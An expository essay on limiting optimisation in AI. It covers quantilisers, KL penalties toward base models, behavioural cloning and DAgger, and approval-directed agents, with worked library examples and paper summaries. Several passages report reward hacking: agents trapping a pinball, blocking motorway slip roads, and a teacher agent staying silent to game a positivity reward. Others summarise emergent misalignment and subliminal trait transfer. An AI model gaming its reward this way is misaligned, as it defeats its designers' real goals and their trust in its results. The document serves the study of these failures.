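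Carey tested the method on three modified video games in which the proxy differed from the true score.

| Game | Human games used | Proxy | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Move forward without falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | A high score without trapping the ball |

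To build each quantiliser, he ranked the human games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared quantilisers with q from 0.5 to 0.01 against plain imitation and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers got high proxy scores and low true scores in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers every time.

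The quantilisers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q were not. In the other two games, the quantilisers were somewhat worse than the imitator, so the abstract's claim that quantilising beats the baselines is too strong. The theory gave a guarantee only for Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score, but quantilising worked best in Hopper.

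Lack of data may explain part of this. The top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. The bound applies to a perfect quantiliser, whereas Carey's networks only approximated one.

### Where the bound gives little protection

How much protection the 1/q bound gives depends on the base distribution. If ordinary practice includes a rare disaster that the proxy scores highly, quantilising makes the disaster more common. The library gained from quantilising at q = 0.3 because E is worth only −100. If E were worth less than about −347, the agent would do worse than ordinary practice.

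A very predictable base leaves little room for improvement. If the librarian would keep the usual hours 99% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.3 has at most a 3.3% chance of choosing a different plan. Somebody also has to supply the base probabilities, and nobody can observe how a person behaves in a situation she has never faced. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

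Repeated choices weaken the bound much faster. Suppose a harm occurs only if the library makes a particular choice in each of ten successive weeks, and each choice has a 10% probability in ordinary practice. The sequence then has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If all ten choices score in the top 30%, an agent that quantilises each week with q = 0.3 makes each of them with probability 1/3, and completes the sequence one time in 59,049. This makes the harm (1/0.3)¹⁰, or about 169,000, times more likely. A language model that chose each word this way would have the same problem with long answers.

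The agent can avoid this by quantilising over whole ten-week plans, which again limits the increase to 3.3-fold, but it then gains less. If the weekly scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, choosing each week separately raises the ten-week total by about 11.6 standard deviations of a single week's score, while choosing the ten weeks together raises it by about 3.7.

One critic goes further and claims that quantilising is equivalent to maximising with a short description. Suppose q is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the agent numbers random draws from the base distribution, it should expect to find one in the top millionth after about a million draws, and that draw's number takes about 20 bits to write. A maximiser limited to strategies it can describe in slightly more than 20 bits could choose the same draw, so it does at least as well by the proxy. Conversely, if strategies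 are random computer programs, any particular 20-bit program makes up about a millionth of them, so a quantiliser with a slightly smaller q will score at least as high as the best such program. The critic concludes that a quantiliser is no safer than an AI with limited output, which researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

The second half of this argument requires a base distribution that gives every short program a reasonable probability. Human behaviour doesn't, because people running a library don't pick programs at random. The equivalence is also only between proxy scores, and two agents with equal proxy scores can do very different amounts of harm. The argument is still a good reason to avoid a tiny q, because a one-in-a-million plan may be a short instruction to do something drastic. At q = 0.3, by contrast, the equivalent description is less than two bits long.

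### Penalising KL divergence

Companies that train language models commonly use a different limit. They reward the model for a high proxy score and subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from a base model:

average proxy score − β × KL(new distribution, base distribution)

The result of this trade-off has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Moving a little probability to option a gains its score, R(a), and costs β × (ln(π(a)/D(a)) + 1), where π(a) is its new probability. At the best distribution, the gain minus the cost must be the same for every option, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving probability between them. It follows that

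π(a) is proportional to D(a) × e^(R(a)/β)

so the agent keeps the base distribution but reweights it exponentially. The number β is called the temperature. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating on evidence, with the base distribution as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

At temperature 20, every ten extra visits multiply a plan's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Plan E has 50 more visits than plan A, so its odds relative to A rise twelvefold. After rescaling, E is 6.2 times as likely as in ordinary practice. The quantiliser with q = 0.3 makes E only 3.3 times as likely and still gets a higher proxy score. The average true value falls to 51.2, and even the best temperature, about 300, raises it only 0.01 above ordinary practice.

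Measured by KL divergence, the quantiliser also looks more extreme than the exponential agent, at ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 compared with 0.19. KL divergence rises only a little when an option becomes much more likely but remains rare, so the penalty doesn't put a fixed cap on how much likelier any one option can become.

### Errors that are too large for the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it treats the proxy as the true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If proxy scores in ordinary practice are heavy-tailed, some agents have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, these agents achieve no more of it than the base does.

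An agent can raise its average score while diverging little from ordinary practice by producing an enormous score very rarely. Suppose an answer with a score of t has probability 1/t³ in ordinary practice. An agent that gives it with probability 10/t adds about 10 to its average score. If t is 1,000, the divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, the average rises by the same amount but the divergence is only 0.0003. This method fails when scores follow a bell curve, because extreme answers are then so rare in ordinary practice that the divergence grows with t.

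A quantiliser can't use this trick, because it can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer above 1/q in a billion. But Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all options above a threshold, which makes it a quantiliser. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a true value with much lighter tails, the agent's average true value falls back towards the base distribution's average as the threshold rises and q shrinks, as in the earlier example with Cauchy errors. The cap on probabilities still prevents the agent from doing great harm, but with a very small q the agent gains almost nothing over the base distribution.

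Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is the problematic assumption. If large errors occur only on mediocre answers, for example, a search for high scores mostly finds those answers.

They then examined the tails of the score distributions of two small open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. They found no sign that the trick would work on these models, but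 they could not search every possible sequence.

Researchers have nevertheless seen true quality fall when they optimise such models too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why current training works. Designers could prevent the extreme case by capping the proxy, but an agent that trades shares would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

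### A penalty towards a learned imitator

In practice, the base is usually a model trained to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the penalty. Suppose the librarian would never burn the archive, but a model of her gives it a 0.5% chance because its training data don't rule it out. An agent that matches the model exactly, and so burns the archive 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from her. So even if the model predicts the librarian well, keeping the agent close to the model doesn't ensure that it stays close to her.

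Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which people behave the same way until some new event happens, then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit all past data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the variant takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give it about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can then wait for the event and follow the variant for a one-off KL penalty of about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

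This penalty doesn't depend on how careful the people were, and more data raises it extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Self-driving cars, similarly, still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The unmodified Mixtral model played the student and served as the base. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

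The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start, because once both teacher and student were silent, the base model also predicted more silence. The agent allowed 20 nats of divergence could stay silent for the rest of the conversation, and the agent allowed 10 nats partly succeeded. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85%.

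With a budget of 10 nats, a quantiliser could use a q of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The imitator overestimated how likely people are to engage in simple behaviour, and the agent exploited the error. The experiment supports the claim that penalising an agent for departing from an imitator can lead to simple, unhelpful behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns.

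The same objection applies to a quantiliser with a learned base distribution, because the bound then limits its harm relative to the imitator's rather than people's.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses give the reading clubs 8%, 9% and 10%, it uses 8%, and if one of them gives burning the archive 0%, it uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. It asks less often as it learns. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the people being imitated. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator with a practical amount of computation, so Cohen and colleagues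 could not test it.

### Proxies that are correlated with the true value

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true value in ordinary behaviour. They measure this by the correlation r between the proxy and the true value under the base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy scores lower on the true value than the base policy does.

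They prove a lower limit on how much the agent improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that score under the base distribution. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the ratio of each action's probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the base. It is the average of this ratio over actions drawn from the new behaviour, minus 1. It penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does, but does not cap them as a quantiliser does.

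In a library that never pays people to walk in and out, the correlation between recorded visits and true value is 0.99. For an agent that always chooses the reading clubs, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 12.1, and the actual gain is 12.5. Adding plan E at its usual 1% lowers the correlation to 0.04. For the quantiliser with q = 0.3, the formula now allows a loss of about 102, although the agent actually gains 5.8. One rare plan makes the guarantee useless, and a designer who had not seen that plan would still think the correlation was 0.99.

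Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often the agent ends up in each situation and what it does there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions the agent takes in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Small changes added up to a large one in the ten-week library sequence too.

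They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
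| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the base. In the traffic simulation, for example, cars blocked the motorway's slip roads to raise the average speed. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but gave little or no improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings, where penalising occupancy worked better. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on situations alone did better than chi-squared, reaching −10.24. For the language model, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are the same, because each answer is a single choice.

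These figures use the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. The formula suggests a value, but she needs to know r to use it. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty, which makes a poor guess less harmful.

### Choosing how far to go

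All these methods require somebody to choose a setting, whether q, a temperature or a KL budget. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good setting exists in Marklund and colleagues' model but does not provide a way to find it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for three ways of selecting among a model's answers, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger. Its method finds the peak by calibrating once against samples of the true reward, or against a more expensive judge that stands in for it. This is practical where people can recognise a good answer, though any mistakes the judge makes will affect the calibration.

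*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on models that control robots from images and instructions. The system proposed 75 candidate actions and either took the one with the highest predicted score or, in the softer settings, spread its choice over several high-scoring ones. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some softer settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft one lost most of the gain.

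*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corrects the scores instead of keeping the agent close to the base. A reward model is accurate mainly on typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer the model is uncertain about. An agent could then use an unusual answer that it has good reason to trust, which a KL penalty would discourage. The method would not protect the library from plan E, because the library can predict quite precisely how many visits it would get by paying people to walk in.

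## Imitating people instead of scoring outcomes

A quantiliser still needs a proxy to rank its options, but an agent that copies people needs no score, because it aims to do what a person would do in the same situation. A person's values shape her behaviour, so an agent that reproduces the behaviour also reproduces much of the effect of those values, even if nobody has stated them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to show a robot than to specify.

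Imitation also avoids having to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, at least in familiar situations. Armstrong and Mindermann's five explanations of why the librarian buys crime novels differ on what she wants but predict the same purchases, and an imitator only has to predict the purchases.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning, with a person's demonstrations as the training data. It works as follows:

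1. Someone records demonstrations, which list the situations a person faced and the action she took in each.
2. A model, usually a neural network, takes a situation and gives each available action a probability.
3. The training program calculates a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted. The usual loss for one decision is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took.
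4. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, and repeats this many times.
5. When the agent has to act, it draws an action from the model's probabilities.

Suppose the town library has records of 100 decisions, in which it chose plan A 40 times, B 30 times, C 20 times, D 9 times and E once. A model that gives every plan a probability of 20% has an average loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A model that matches the recorded frequencies exactly has the lowest possible average loss, about 1.31.

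This perfect imitator gets an average true value of 55.9, the same as ordinary practice, and it still chooses plan E, paying people to walk in and out, one time in a hundred. If it dropped E and kept the other plans in proportion, it would average 57.5. But a model that gave E no probability would have an infinite loss, because E appears once in the records. Training rewards matching the records, so the model learns the faults in them along with the good habits. The designers could delete E from the records, but they would first have to judge that it was a mistake.

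### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will face the same kinds of cases in use as in training. But an imitator's own actions affect what it faces next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrations don't cover. If the library agent shelves a delivery in the wrong order, it may have no example of how to fix this, because the librarian never made that mistake.

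Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the imitator errs at an average rate of ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. The imitator's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 10. If errors did not compound, the extra loss would be at most Tε, or 0.1.

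The expected penalty reaches the full 10 units only if the risk of error is concentrated at the start. For example, an agent with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could have a 10% chance of an error on the first step and no chance of one later. If that error leaves the agent stuck in a state with a penalty of 1 unit at every step, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the same risk is spread evenly over the steps, the expected penalty is about 4.9.

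*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes an algorithm called DAgger that obtains the missing demonstrations. The learner first trains on records of the demonstrator's actions. It then acts for itself, and the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds her answers to its data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process.

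With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can repair any mistake at a cost of 2 units, the limit in the example is 0.2. If some mistakes are irreparable, u can be as high as 100, and the limit is 10 again. DAgger did better than earlier methods at a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In both games a half-trained agent can crash and start again, which may not be possible in a real library or on a real road.

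### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that an agent can often avoid the quadratic cost without asking the demonstrator anything. They first consider a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. The agent chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is hers, by minimising the logarithmic loss described above on n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average total reward falls short of hers by at most

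8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward for the whole task. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to a tenth of R, however many steps the task has. If each step can earn up to 1 unit, R equals the number of steps, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square.

The proof considers whole demonstrations. The imitator and the demonstrator face the same situations until their actions first differ, so the imitator loses at most R times the chance that they ever differ. The training losses along one demonstration add up to −ln of the probability of the entire sequence, so training already reduces the chance that they differ. Ross and Bagnell's arithmetic remains correct for a given ε, but a longer demonstration contains more evidence, so the imitator can reach a lower ε.

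This result requires the agent to use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of demonstrations it needs can again grow with the square of the task's length, and querying the demonstrator can help. In the worst case, the same growth occurs if the demonstrator chooses at random among several actions, and querying does not prevent it. That case matters here because people rarely act the same way every time.

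The agent may also be unable to represent the demonstrator's policy, as when a small network copies a large one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds that querying the demonstrator can then make the task easier. If the librarian chooses between two equally good suppliers by some complicated habit, an agent that learns how valuable each choice is to her can ignore the habit. In the paper's simulations, an agent that combined queries with estimated values did better than behavioural cloning, DAgger and a method that estimated values from recordings alone, especially when its network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. The agent never sees a reward, but its designers must supply a set of possible value functions that includes the demonstrator's, which brings back part of the problem that imitation avoided.

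Robots face a further difficulty because a motor command can be slightly wrong, whereas the library's choice among five plans either matches the librarian's or doesn't. An error of one millimetre that doubles at every step exceeds a metre after ten steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances naturally die away. In one simulation of a system they designed to be hard, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands.

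In the worst case, an imitator's shortfall relative to its demonstrator grows exponentially with the length of the task, though Foster and colleagues found no increase when they tested a simulated walking robot. An imitator can reduce the problem by committing to several actions at a time, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

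### Copying actions without their reasons

A model can predict a person's actions accurately from the wrong cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) describes an imitator that can see its previous action and learns to repeat it, because people's successive actions are usually similar.

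de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving an imitator more information can therefore make it perform worse. Their remedy is to test which cues matter, either by acting in the environment or by asking the expert. With the coffee robot, someone could simply move the bowl during training.

The same confusion could affect values. Suppose the librarian closes the reading room early on Thursdays because a choir practises next door. If the choir moves to Tuesdays, she will change the hours, but an agent that has learned only "close early on Thursdays" will not.

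Some situations have no demonstrations. If the library floods for the first time, the agent must extrapolate from an explanation of why the librarian acts as she does. The five explanations of her purchases may imply different responses to the flood, so the agent faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again when it most needs to know what she values.

The demonstrator also limits how well the agent can do. The library's reading clubs are worth 70, but a perfect imitator will choose them only 9% of the time because that is how often the library chooses them. In a post on Arbital, Christiano accepts that such agents have only as much foresight as their users. He thinks this is partly why they are safe, since an agent that does only what a person would do won't carry out a plan that no person would think of. An imitator can still be faster and cheaper than the person it copies, and people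 could use such agents to improve their own decisions.

### Asking for unusually good results

Designers who want an agent to outperform its demonstrator can train a model to predict actions from both the situation and the result that followed. They then give the model a high target result, and it predicts the action that would typically lead to it. The Decision Transformer is a well-known system of this type.

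This brings selection back. If the library asks what it did when it recorded 100 visits, the answer is always plan E. The agent is only predicting, but it behaves exactly like a maximiser of recorded visits. If the library asks for 200 visits, the records contain no answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training does not constrain what a model does when asked for a result far above any in its data.

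Another problem is that an imitator can copy actions that succeeded only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that the recorded agent chose equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and −6 the other half, and the third gives random rewards that are never exactly 1. When the reward was 1, the agent had therefore taken the first action two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. An imitator told to get a reward of 1 copies those proportions and averages (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17. More data cannot help, because the imitator has already learned correctly how often each action preceded a reward of 1.

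Paster and colleagues group similar behaviour and label each group with its average result, so that the agent no longer mistakes luck for skill. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. This method would not protect the library, because plan E reliably produces visits, and an agent that isn't misled by luck just pursues the proxy more effectively.

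*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that an agent that imitates only successful attempts gets the largest first-order improvement in the success rate possible within a limit on chi-squared divergence. The data determine this limit. In each situation, the relative improvement in the success rate from changing the action taken there equals the divergence. If the library counts 70 or more visits as a success, imitating its successes raises the success rate from 30% to 100%. The relative improvement and the chi-squared divergence from ordinary practice are both 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33.

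An agent that imitates its own successes changes little when its actions have little effect on success. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. An agent that starts by choosing them equally often and then imitates its successes chooses the better one 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. But if designers repeated the step 100 times, the agent would choose the better action about 88% of the time, and with further rounds it would approach a maximiser.

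One exact round cannot lower the success rate, but this guarantee applies only to success as the designers define it. Russo warns that setting a threshold on a score can amplify improvement while harming the true objective. In the library example, imitating only results of 80 or more visits is the same as quantilising with q = 0.1, which does worse than ordinary practice.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

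In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) instead make the imitator more cautious than an ordinary copy. Their agent, an earlier form of Cohen and Bengio's pessimistic imitator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to act.

The agent ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05, the agent keeps the first three. It drops the fourth because 0.02 is less than 0.05 times the combined probability of all four, which is 1.

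In a test of a simple version, the imitator learned to copy an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with about half a million hypotheses about her habits and ran for 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked her for help an average of about 487 times per run, which is about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

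The method's guarantee, unlike DAgger's, does not depend on being able to restart after a disaster. The true hypothesis stays among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability the agent gave it at the start. While it does, the agent is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be, and any action, including those she takes for the agent, is at most twice as likely at a given step as it would be if she had acted alone.

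The agent also asks less and less often. If θ is its chance of asking at each step and A is the number of available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this limit is finite, θ must approach 0. But with five actions, w at one in a million and α at one in a hundred million, the limit is about 10³². The agent could therefore ask for help at every step for longer than anyone could wait, and the guarantee would still hold.

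By their most general theorem, an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. With the same numbers, the theorem gives a useful limit only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below one in a number with more than 20 billion digits. The travel-agent test suggests that the method can work far better than these limits guarantee, though the test used a very simple world.

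Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. The agent's hypotheses must include the true demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human, and designers must choose α without knowing w. The comparison of events assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it. A faithful imitator also copies the demonstrator's faults.

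### Language models as imitators of text

The largest imitation project so far is language model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token of a huge collection of text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that this is a special case of behavioural cloning. The preceding text is the situation, the next token is the action, and the loss is again −ln p.

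The demonstrators are everyone who wrote the training text, so the model does not acquire one person's values. It learns to continue both careful and dishonest arguments in the same manner, and the text it receives affects which kind it writes. A perfect predictor would reproduce common misconceptions wherever people usually write them, just as the perfect library imitator reproduces plan E.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds for a model that matches its source, but no model of limited size can represent all this text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then increase with the text's length. They measure the gap between the model's distribution of whole texts and the true one by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two are identical. Standard training may find a model whose gap exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to the text's length.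 They prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this in general. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the known ones need too much computation to be practical.

Other experiments show that models can learn more than the content they copy. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training requests said the flawed code was for a computer-security class. The model therefore learned something about why a writer might produce such code, as well as how to produce it.

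Copied outputs can also transmit traits that people cannot see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. This worked when the two models had the same starting model, but generally not otherwise. Imitation relies on behaviour to transmit values that nobody has stated, but behaviour can also transmit values that nobody wanted to pass on. Checking each demonstration for bad content may not be enough to exclude them.

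### Whether a good imitator must pursue goals

People plan, so a model that predicts them well may have to plan too. For example, a model probably couldn't reliably predict a strong chess player's next move without working out where the possible moves lead. Researchers disagree about whether this planning could direct the model's own behaviour towards a goal that people don't share.

Christiano argues that imitators are robust because even a very crude model of people implies that they would not kill themselves or their users. On Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that a system trained to predict people might model them as maximising expected utility, but with a utility function, beliefs and a decision theory slightly different from their real ones. In a new situation, it might then predict, and carry out, an action that follows from this model but kills the users.

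Christiano replies that this would be an absurdly bad prediction of what a person would do. He thinks the main question is how hard it would be for the system to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. Carey adds that the outcome also depends on how the system chooses its action. If it samples from a distribution close to human behaviour, actions near the right one may also be acceptable. If it searches for the action that best fits its theory of people, it may find an extreme one, as any maximiser might.

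Low training error cannot settle this, because two models can agree on every demonstration and still differ in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. Yudkowsky's objection shows that one of these models could be dangerous, but not that training would favour it over a model that predicts ordinary human caution. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator would ask for help if it considered both models plausible and recognised before acting that they disagreed. A single network trained by behavioural cloning doesn't have this safeguard built in.

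## Choosing the action an overseer would approve of

One time in a hundred, a perfect imitator of the town library pays people to walk in and out, because the library's records contain that plan. The librarian would probably reject the plan if she heard it described and had an afternoon to think. People often judge actions better than they choose them, so an agent might do better by predicting her judgement than her behaviour.

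Christiano proposed this design in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. His Arbital article *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur works from predictions, Hugh rarely has to rate anything and can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also decide in a second by predicting the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought.

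### What the overseer has to know

Idealised deliberation over whole futures requires people who can judge worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, but judging an action requires much less. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An agent that maximises an outcome score is trying to get the diamond, so the right choice is the box that holds it. An approval-directed agent only needs an overseer who can work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the agent knows.

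Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. An overseer who has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long as the agent will rate opening A highest, so the agent opens A. An agent that wanted the diamond would do the same. The overseer has to know everything relevant that the agent knows, but doesn't need to know anything more.

The designers also don't need to choose a decision theory, a utility function or a prior for the agent to keep forever. If a theory recommends something that people would find repugnant, the overseer will give that action a low rating. The library's designers don't have to say how much children's reading is worth relative to the archive, because the overseer can consider each choice when it arises. She may still be unable to rank two plans, and asking her for numerical ratings could hide this.

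The overseer also has to rate actions in a way that allows for the agent's uncertainty. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead judge the action by what Arthur knew, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Or he could make the ratings reflect what is at stake. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse, Arthur takes the detour. In this second method, the size of the differences between ratings has to be meaningful, as with the traveller's utilities, but only for the options Arthur faces.

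### Approval is still something to maximise

An approval-directed agent is a maximiser that looks for the action a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is how good the overseer would consider a on reflection. Although nobody has written V out, the agent tries to maximise it just as another agent might try to maximise the number of recorded visits.

The action this search finds depends on what the overseer understands. If the librarian knows that plan E consists of paying people to walk in and out, she rates it at −100 and the reading clubs at 70, so the agent runs the clubs. If she sees only the forecast visitor counts, she rates E at 100 and the clubs at 80, so the agent pays people. If the agent thinks there is a probability s that she would realise what E involves, the expected ratings are 100 − 200s for E and 80 − 10s for the clubs, and the agent chooses the clubs if s is above about 10.5%.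 The threshold was the same for an agent that was unsure whether the town wanted only visits.

The search also magnifies mistakes in the agent's predictions. An imitator that wrongly gives a harmful action a 1% probability takes it 1% of the time, but an approval-directed agent that wrongly predicts the highest rating for that action takes it every time. Carey's worry about imitators that search instead of sampling applies here too. A designer could limit how often the agent took any one overrated action by using predicted approval as a quantiliser's proxy, but the agent would then often take actions it expected the overseer to rate below the best.

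### The case for agents without long-run goals

Christiano uses the term "act-based" for approval-directed agents, imitators and agents that learn what their users want them to do at the moment. All three serve people's short-term preferences, but an approval-directed agent serves the ones people would have after thinking. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, a forum comment, explains the distinction using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests before any search. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a long search.

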